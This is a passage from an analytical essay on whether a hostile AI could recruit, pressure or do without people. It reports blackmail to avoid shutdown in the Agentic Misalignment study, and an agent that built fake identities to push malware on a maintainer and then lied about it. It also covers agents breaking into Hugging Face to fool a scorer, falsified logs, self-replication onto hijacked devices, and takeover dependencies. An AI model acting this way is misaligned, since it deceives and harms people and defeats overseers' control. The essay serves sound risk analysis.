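Early on, few people seem to have done jobs for AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 job listings public on 20 February. These had drawn 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing, so there was no shortage of willing workers. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. The paper's breakdown of hires suggests that workers had taken about 295 of the 12,049 places on offer, or 2.4%. The paper also states that 97.4% of listings were at least partly filled, which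 can't be right, because its own table lists 168 of the 303 as still open. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it, and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

The site's early totals are doubtful. IT-Administrator's *RentAHuman.ai* repeated a claim of more than 11,000 completed jobs. The site's homepage later advertised 12,049 "total bounties", which is the number of places in the 303 listings, so the earlier total may also have counted places on offer rather than completed jobs. The German newspaper Die Zeit reported that leaked data from the site contained no completed bookings, according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a retelling by a company that sells AI tools.

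Workers' own accounts are consistent with this. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes two days WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent looking for work on the site. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him, which put him off. A Mexican content creator did follow an agent's instructions for two days to release a captive lobster into the sea. Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, a Romanian report, says that human operators supervised the project and described pictures and videos to the agent. The man said he was never paid.

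By autumn, people were completing some errands. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, reports that somebody in Budapest earned $70 for spending two hours holding up a sign that said an AI had hired them, but the requester was an artist trying out the site. In Porto, somebody earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, with no reason given in the listing.

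People also post most of the listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) examined 779 listings, 404 of which requesters had already cancelled. The requester was labelled as human in 676 and as an agent or bot in 72. These labels can be wrong in either direction. In February, nearly all the listings had the human label, although about a third had arrived through channels built for software. People can use those channels too.

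A hostile AI could probably use such a site for small, lawful jobs, and the Porto errand suggests it wouldn't always need to explain them. It would have more trouble judging the quality of the work, and it would lose workers it didn't pay.

### Jobs

Andon Labs, a start-up that lets AI agents run real businesses to see what goes wrong, has tested longer commitments. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Another agent recruited a barista for Andon Labs' café in much the same way, according to Fortune (2026).

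Some applicants may not have known that an AI was interviewing them. Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*, a summary of other outlets' reports, says that Luna admitted to being an AI when asked but did not always say so at the start of a call. The summary puts early spending on stock at about $15,000 and sales at about $2,000. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna made mistakes with the staff rota and placed large, unnecessary orders.

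People will therefore accept a job from an AI and work under its direction for weeks. But Fortune notes that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. With a contract from a registered company, the staff had little reason to worry that an AI chose the stock. Andon Labs also supplied the money and the lease, which a hostile AI would lack.

### Loyalty without recruitment

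Some people have acted on a model's behalf without any request from it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and within days OpenAI let paying subscribers use it again. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Supporters signed petitions and posted under the slogan #keep4o, but OpenAI retired the model on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

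Huiqian Lai's *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o available. Some users relied on GPT-4o for their work, while others described it as a companion and grieved for it. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o had done nothing to organise them.

The first protest helped keep a model available for about six more months, which is something a hostile AI would want. An AI that deliberately encouraged such feelings, and told its users how to act on them, could presumably achieve more. But the supporters mostly wrote posts, signed petitions and cancelled subscriptions, which are easy and legal ways to put pressure on a company. Renting a server for an escaped copy would be a much bigger commitment, and most supporters would probably want to know why the rental had to be secret.

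### Blackmail and pressure

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) is the usual evidence that an AI might threaten people. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it decided the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it decided it was being tested.

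In a follow-up, Francesca Gomez (2025) ran the same scenario 66,600 times on ten models. The blackmail rate fell from 39% to about 1% when the models could report concerns to someone who was guaranteed to pause the shutdown and review it. Such a channel could help with models that resort to blackmail for lack of another option, but a hostile AI would have little reason to use it.

Neither study shows how people respond to blackmail by an AI, because the executive was fictional. A real executive might give in, since he would only have to cancel a shutdown, or he might confess to his wife or call the IT department. Researchers could not ethically test this on people who didn't know they were in an experiment.

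Something close to this happened by accident in July 2026, while AISI was testing how well agents could solve cyber security challenges on simulated networks. It had run the test 122 times with seven models, giving them open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all runs within an hour.

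AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort between 25 and 28 July.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who approve changes to the code, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept its contribution. When a GitHub user publicly pointed out the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history and claimed it had included the malware by accident. The Record reports that it also arranged more fake endorsements and timed them to look like independent opinions. It considered starting again under a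 new name. As part of the same effort, it sent strangers messages and files through a file-transfer service to try to get them or their AI coding assistants to run harmful code.

None of these attempts worked. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

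The agents were not hostile AIs in the sense used here, because they were trying to complete a task that AISI had set. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope, but agents also went beyond it in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told them not to deceive people. According to the technical paper that Willison quotes, it is also uncertain whether the most active agent realised that the maintainer was real. Still, the incident shows that a current agent can invent people and a story to pressure a stranger, and keep going after somebody catches it.

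One refusal is weak evidence of how often people would refuse. Maintainers expect malicious contributions, and their work is public, so others can warn them. A lonely employee with a password might be easier to pressure. The agent also had only about three days. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a small program found in many Linux systems, while apparently fake accounts complained that the maintainer was too slow. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and added a hidden back door in early 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins took half a second longer than they should have. The method can therefore work on a careful person if the attacker is patient, but current agents rarely have the chance to be.

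### Skilled work by beginners

Someone willing to help an AI may still be unable to do the job. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory by randomly assigning 153 people with little experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted standard tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

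Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from AI. The group with AI did somewhat better in four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. A pooled analysis estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

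The trial ran from June to August 2025, so it provides no direct evidence about the models of late 2026. The participants also decided when to ask for help, whereas an AI directing a worker through a camera might notice a mistake that the worker wouldn't think to mention. Even so, the result fits Bleek's conclusion from Aum Shinrikyo that practical laboratory knowledge is hard to get from reading. A hostile AI with money would probably do better to hire professionals, who would be more likely to recognise a dangerous order.

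### From an errand to a crime

No study has measured how many people would commit a serious crime because an AI asked them to. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents could carry out physical crimes through workers hired on sites such as Fiverr, Upwork and RentAHuman, but it makes a legal argument and doesn't test whether the workers would agree.

Some listings already ask for dubious things. Mehta and Deshkumar tried out simple screening rules that flagged 52 of their 303 listings, with one false alarm. The flagged listings included requests to create accounts for other people, to stand in for someone under a false identity, and to pass on a login code for $60. The researchers found direct evidence only of humans behind such requests. They also cite earlier work in which about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved similar abuse, so there has long been a market for minor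 online fraud. However, the listings don't show how many workers did what was asked.

Some people will commit serious crimes for a stranger online. In 2025 a British court jailed Dylan Earl for 17 years over an arson attack on a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Earl had contacted someone acting for Russia's Wagner Group on the messaging app Telegram, and he recruited other men, who set the fire in March 2024. Most of the plot required only messages and promises of money, which an AI could also supply. The police caught the men, but only after the warehouse had burned.

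To recruit an accomplice this way, an AI needs somebody to accept before somebody else reports it. Suppose it approaches people one at a time. Each accepts with probability a, reports the offer to somebody who acts on it with probability b, and otherwise ignores it. The chance of finding an accomplice before a report ends the search is

a / (a + b)

If one person in a thousand accepts and one in a hundred makes an effective report, the AI succeeds about 9% of the time. If it were three times as good at getting people to accept, like the AI that raised money for Save the Children, it would succeed 23% of the time. If only one person in ten thousand made an effective report, it would succeed 91% of the time even without the extra persuasive skill. These rates are invented, but a reporting rate that low is not absurd, because people often receive criminal offers and scam messages and mostly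 delete them. An AI could also improve its odds by approaching people who already sell illegal services, though some of them will be police officers or informers.

The Porto errand suggests that an AI could avoid this search by dividing a crime among contractors who don't know its purpose, but that works only for jobs that seem innocent on their own. A locksmith, for example, will probably still ask for proof that the customer owns the building.

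## What AI agents can do, and have done, on real networks

An AI that meant to hire or threaten people would first have to stay running and get money or computing power, and it could attempt both over the internet. Researchers have measured many of the skills this takes. During 2026, agents also broke into real organisations, mostly during tests that went wrong.

### How long a task agents can finish

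METR measures a model's time horizon by giving it tasks that skilled people have already done against the clock, then fitting a curve to its success rate. If a task takes a person t hours, the model completes it with probability

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where h is its time horizon at a 50% success rate and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR put h at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, three and a half hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Its figure for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, but METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models of late 2026 may therefore have much longer horizons than anyone has measured.

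Even a model with a long time horizon fails often. With h at 16 hours and k at 1, close to what METR's early results implied, a model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person four hours, but only about 9% of those that take a working month. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks of ten minutes or less. Retries can make up for this, as in the earlier model of a long plan. They suit hacking fairly well because an agent can usually tell whether a login has worked, but failed attempts leave traces.

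### Simulated attacks

AISI tests hacking ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and in May a newer version did so in six of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance, but either result implies a high success rate at each step. If the steps were independent and equally hard, an agent would have to get each one right 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.3), and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so these results don't show how long an agent could stay inside a well-guarded one.

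In September 2026, AISI also reported how often models attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, in simulations with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse turned off. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, completed an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have been more inclined to misbehave, or it may have tried just as often and made fewer mistakes, since the figures count only completed attacks. The improvement in skill matters more for a hostile AI, which is assumed to try.

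### Making copies

An AI that runs only on its developer's computers stops when the developer switches it off, so a hostile AI would have reason to copy itself elsewhere. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on tests of self-replication skills rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. On an early version of the tests, seven leading models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by dealing with companies that rent it out, but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep access to them. AISI cautions that even a model that passed every part of the test might not manage the whole process, and real conditions would be harder.

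*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and leave a working copy of an AI running there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, and the older Claude Opus 4 in 6%. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% and GPT-5 in none.

But Claude and GPT installed copies of Qwen, not of themselves. Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download its files. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their own models' files on protected servers, so a hostile AI from either company would have to steal its own files before it could copy itself. The Qwen copies were also weaker than the models that installed them. They could attack further machines, but the two Qwen models succeeded in only 6% to 33% of their attempts. At 33%, a copy would have to attack about three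 computers to produce one more copy, and do so before somebody removed it.

In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether AI could spread through cheap household devices, which often have poor security. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), the researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on fifteen Android television boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced one token every two and a half seconds. In a separate test, GLM-5.2, a more capable open model, spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. The simulated devices didn't ask for a password, so Anthropic calls this result an upper bound on real-world success.

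The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. For now, models small enough to run on such devices aren't good enough to spread. Anthropic expected small models to reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, the researchers imagine a slow "digital slime mold" living on insecure machines.

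An AI of that kind would have very little computing power. The criminals who run the Kimwolf botnet have hijacked more than two million devices, mostly Android television boxes. If each copy of the AI needed fifteen boxes, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies. Those copies would be so slow that together they would produce only as much text as 5,200 copies running at ten tokens a second, the speed assumed in the earlier estimate of 8 million copies.

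The copies would also keep losing parts. When internet providers quarantined customers infected by Mirai, an older network of the same kind, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers nobody had notified. If infections disappear at a constant rate, 92% in 14 days means that a device stays infected for five and a half days on average. A model divided among fifteen boxes would lose the first one after about nine hours. Each box holds a different part of the model, so the copy would stop working unless it had spares, which the AI would also have to find and keep under its control.

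### Money and computing power

An AI with money could rent better computers. So far, agents have struggled to run real businesses. Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a San Francisco shop, which spent far more on stock than it earned from early sales. Agents do better in the company's simulated test, in which they start with $500 and run a vending machine business for a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. That is a profit of about $20 a day, more than the $9 a day that, by the earlier estimate, a copy would have to earn to cover its computing costs. But simulated customers and suppliers may be easier to deal with than real ones, and the test provides the starting money and a legal business.

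An AI could also take computing power without paying for it. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, scientists linked with Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. This is a rare example of an agent gaining a resource without being asked to. However, mining usually earns little on ordinary computers, and whoever pays for the electricity may investigate the bill.

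Stolen access to a large cloud provider would be worth much more. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an agent that spent two weeks in October and November 2026 trying to break into Perplexity, an AI search company. It was looking for credentials that would let it run two of the newest AI models on Amazon's cloud at someone else's expense. At one point it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity's agent system flagged the attack on 2 November, between five and nine days after the attacker created its first accounts, and the attack failed. Related attacks reportedly obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

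An unidentified operator had chosen the goal, so this was misuse. But the agent worked almost entirely on its own, and a hostile AI without computers would have reason to pursue the same goal. Stolen credentials might not last long, because running a thousand copies of the AI would add about $9,000 a day to the victim's bill at the price used earlier.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the best-documented break-in of 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each task requires an agent to retrieve a hidden code by using one particular security flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved that way, and agents given one of these looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet,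 but they discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

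Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden codes. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained a code the wrong way. Many attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find information there about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working passwords that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and the next day another agent ran commands on the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

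The agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. They had assumed, based on a paper about the test, that OpenAI was checking the records in that way. It wasn't, and they could have passed just by submitting the codes. Having 1,200 agents did not correct the mistake. Copies that share a blind spot like this are poor judges of a plan, but this one did not stop them from breaking into a company.

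The agents were much better at organising work. One agent inherited the notes of an earlier agent with the same task, then sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents agreed on words for reserving a job or calling a halt, and a few began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. They also overwrote one another's work and got into disputes.

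Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from a risky experiment. One promised to do so and then tried to put it off for two hours, but apparently went ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its word. At the height of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

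The argument from numbers depends on copies being able to find one another and cooperate without permission, and this is the best evidence so far that they can. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, which probably helped. The agents also had the same aim, so none had much to gain by betraying the others. Their message board was on OpenAI's system, where staff could have read it.

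Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to go through about 1,300 very long records. They warn that these copies made mistakes and may have described the agents too favourably, and that nobody can rule out deliberate deception. The broad outline of the attack is more certain than the details, because OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated it separately and found matching evidence.

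### How long people took to notice

OpenAI missed several warnings before the attack, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to OpenAI's published findings, an agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and an internal team saw some of this activity around then. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the software store. A security alert the next day led staff to the test responsible, but they decided not to stop it.

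On 4 July the agents generated so much traffic that the store crashed. Staff then found an unauthorised account, took the system offline, made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. The agents were using a new message board within about a day.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, two days after they first ran commands on its servers. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after an alert about agents on its own servers. This was nine days after the break-in and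 69 days after the first note.

Most of the attack was over before Hugging Face acted. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process had ended their runs. The agents had broken into another company's servers but were still running on OpenAI's, so they depended on computers that other people controlled.

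On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator rights. The next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The incident shows that one AI's access can pass to another if people don't clean up thoroughly, though nothing suggests that the earlier agents meant to help a later model.

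### Other break-ins of 2026

Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during testing, using basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. None of the three had noticed, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* attributes the break-ins to a misconfigured test environment, which gave the models internet access between April and July. It lists a similar case from May, in which one of Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems. It also says that in July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false anonymous tip about a murder.

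In June an OpenAI agent bypassed controls on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files but that nobody found patient records among them. OpenAI's agents also wrote files inside the Medicare system and accessed three other Australian government sites. OpenAI apologised in September.

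India's cyber security agency, CERT-In, announced on 15 October that AI developers had told it of similar intrusions. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that agents read personal data and confidential business records, and that none of the affected organisations detected them. An unnamed official quoted in The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* said that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that the damage was fairly limited.

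Outsiders found another group of agents running on the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* reports that the agents were trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use, and had begun probing protected systems to get past a map service's bot defences. Tencent confirmed that the agents came from tests of other companies' models.

| Target and agents | Date | Who noticed | Made public | Apparent motive | Access afterwards |
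|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Claude) | April–July | Anthropic | July | To complete a test | None reported |
| Three companies (Gemini) | May | Unclear | Unclear | Probably to complete a test | None reported |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | June | Apparently OpenAI | September | Unclear | None reported |
| OpenAI's own research systems (OpenAI) | 26 June–20 July | OpenAI | August | To complete or cheat on tests | Regained after a clean-up, then removed |
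| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 10–13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | To learn how a test was scored | Cut off on 13 July |
| Indian organisations (several developers) | Unclear | The developers | 15 October | To complete research or test tasks | Agents reused an exposed credential in separate operations |
| Chinese map service (agents on Tencent's cloud) | By October | Outside researchers | October | To answer a question about a zoo | No sign that they reached private systems |

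The three organisations that Claude entered and the Indian organisations learned about the intrusions from AI developers, who found them by reviewing their own agents' actions. Nobody would be reviewing the actions of a hostile AI on rented or hijacked machines, so its discovery would depend mainly on its victims, who were poor at detecting intrusions in these cases. But most of these intruders only read data. An AI that moved money or ran thousands of copies of itself would give victims more to notice, such as extra charges on a bill.

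The table can only include break-ins that somebody discovered and made public. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Some were far milder than a break-in. The researchers who found the group of agents on Tencent's cloud think similar groups probably remain undiscovered.

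### Skilled agents with narrow aims

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that in her personal view the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one. The attack supports the worriers on several points that used to be speculative. Agents combined discoveries that probably none of them would have made alone, kept going for days and broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. People at OpenAI saw parts of this but didn't recognise what it was.

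Sceptics can point out that the agents in these cases were mostly trying to finish or cheat on a task, and that in no reported case did one try to gain lasting power over people. Fortune reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later reports from India and Tencent describe equally limited aims. The agent that attacked Perplexity sought something closer to power, but a person had given it that goal.

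These motives are a good reason to doubt that today's agents are hostile, but a weaker reason to think that a hostile one would fail. We can't tell whether an agent could stay hidden or outlive its task if it isn't trying to. The OpenAI agents wrote so much to the software store that it crashed, and later left around 20 million files and folders there. A hostile AI would presumably be less conspicuous, though it would also get less done.

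Some evidence suggests that agents can hide what they do. Wijk and colleagues examined agents' records and found that about 7% of the agents had falsified parts of them. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. More careful falsification would be harder to find, so the investigators can't rule it out.

For the test, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, and it says they would have flagged the attack as unsafe. That is reassuring about agents that run under those safeguards, but it doesn't help against a copy running on somebody else's computers, or against one that its developer runs without safeguards, as OpenAI did in July and AISI did in the tests that led to an agent pressuring a software maintainer.

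*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking out of a test environment and breaking into other people's systems, which agents have done, from a full escape, which was still hypothetical in October 2026. The difference affects whether an AI can keep running after its developer shuts it down. As far as anyone has reported, the research model's files never left OpenAI, so no copy kept running elsewhere when the company shut the model down. However, OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving that family of models, then found one more version, with little traffic, on 29 July.

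## Whether an AI could do without people

An AI that got its files out of its developer's building would still run on machines that people power, cool and repair. Many sceptics see this as the strongest obstacle to a takeover, because an AI that defeated the people who run the power stations would soon lose its electricity. How much protection this offers depends on how long the machines would run unattended, how soon robots could do the work, and whether defeated people would stop working. In human wars, defeated people have usually kept working.

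### One data centre for a year

The biggest AI data centres of 2026 draw about one gigawatt. A site that size uses 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as some 800,000 American homes. An efficient gas-fired station would burn about 4 million cubic metres of gas a day to power it. No station keeps a year's supply on site, so somebody has to keep the wells, pipelines and compressors working. A nuclear plant can run for 18 months or more between refuellings, but it needs trained operators around the clock. Solar panels need no fuel, but averaging one gigawatt would take roughly 100 square kilometres of them and enough batteries to last each night.

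The times in this table are rough, and they vary from site to site.

| What the site needs | Who supplies it | What happens if they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Fuel suppliers, power station crews, grid controllers | Batteries last minutes, and diesel generators usually last a day or a few |
| Cooling | Technicians who look after pumps, chillers and water | Chips overheat and switch off within minutes of a complete cooling failure |
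| Repairs | Technicians on site | Computing capacity shrinks over months and years |
| New chips | Chip factories and their thousands of suppliers | Growth stops, and nothing replaces worn-out chips |

Broken chips would disable an AI much more slowly than a power cut would. Meta reported in 2024 that it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Faults in the processors or their memory caused 220 of them. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year if every such fault destroyed a chip. The actual share would probably be lower, since restarting a chip fixes some faults.

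At that rate, a site with half a million chips would lose about 120 a day. During training, one failure can hold up thousands of chips that are working on the same calculation. When a site is only running copies of a finished model, a failure stops just the copies that were using that chip. If a share f of the chips fails each year and nobody repairs anything, the share still working after t years is

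(1 − f)ᵗ

If f is 9%, the share still working is 91% after one year, 62% after five and 39% after ten. The real decline would be faster, because pumps, fans and network switches also wear out, and one broken pump can stop a whole hall of machines.

An AI on its own would find it extremely hard to replace the chips it runs on. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. If a takeover destroyed this industry, the AI might last for years on the chips it already had, but it couldn't expand its computing power.

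A small group of copies would need far less. By the earlier estimate of how much computation a copy uses, about twenty of today's best chips could run a thousand copies, even at a tenth of the chips' rated speed. They would draw around 40 kilowatts, which solar panels on a large warehouse roof could supply with the help of batteries. Perhaps two chips would fail each year. Such a group might keep running after the power grid failed, but it would have nobody to replace broken parts, and it wouldn't control the world.

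### What robots can do

Robots could eventually take over this work. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed over 600,000 that year, nearly three in five of them in China. But robots also need maintenance and replacement. The total grew by only about 400,000, so roughly 200,000 of the new robots must have replaced old ones.

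An industrial robot is typically an arm beside a production line that repeats a programmed movement. Of new robots, 59% went to handling materials and tending machines and 16% to welding and soldering, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. These jobs are very different from climbing into a cooling plant to find out why a pump is making a noise.

People still greatly outnumber robots, even in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, and 1,066 in South Korea, the most automated country. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. If the number of industrial robots keeps doubling every seven years, the world's factories will have one robot per employee in about 40 years.

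An economy that made robots its priority could build them faster. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. The same sixteenfold rise would bring robot production to nearly 10 million a year. The federation's figures imply about 330 million manufacturing employees, and building a robot for each of them would still take over 30 years at that rate. If an AI needed only a tenth as many, it could have them in three or four years. But the American expansion relied on millions of new workers, and an AI would also need people for the first part of its expansion.

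Humanoid robots would suit repair work better, because they can use stairs, doors and tools made for people. But only about 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to the federation's first count, reported in Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The count excludes consumer and military humanoids. Many buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data to train AI models, and they didn't use the robots for productive work. Carmakers, important early customers, were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of robots in their plants.

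Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. The 2026 figure is about thirteen times the number sold in 2025, which is a reason to be cautious about the forecast. Even 1.2 million would be only one humanoid for every 3,000 workers in the world.

Sales figures don't show how well the robots work, and independent tests are scarce. In Stanford University's BEHAVIOR challenge in late 2025, teams trained AI models to control a simulated robot in 50 household tasks. The winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Models have probably improved since then, but a real power station is harder to work in than a simulated kitchen.

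A hostile AI might not have to build robots if it could hijack other people's. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots, including cars and drones, could be one software update away from acting for an adversary. They are mainly concerned with attacks, which are much easier than keeping infrastructure running. A hijacked lorry can block a motorway on the first attempt, but robots running a power station would have to do hundreds of different jobs properly for years. Among other policies, they recommend building robots for specialised tasks, which would make it even harder for an AI to replace people with hijacked robots, because a drone that can only spray crops can't repair a transformer.

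Vermeer and colleagues also point out that people can come to depend on robots. If robots had taken over much of the repair work and then joined an attack, there might be too few trained people left to restore services. Each job that passes from people to robots also makes an AI less dependent on people.

### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, had already examined an AI's dependence on people in the most extreme case, where the AI kills everyone. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), which he wrote with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The three expected it to hold because people are adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered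 only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They didn't count catastrophes that left survivors.

Researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. An AI might cause a nuclear war by deceiving leaders, breaking into control systems, or using a role in launch decisions that a government had given it. But even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive.

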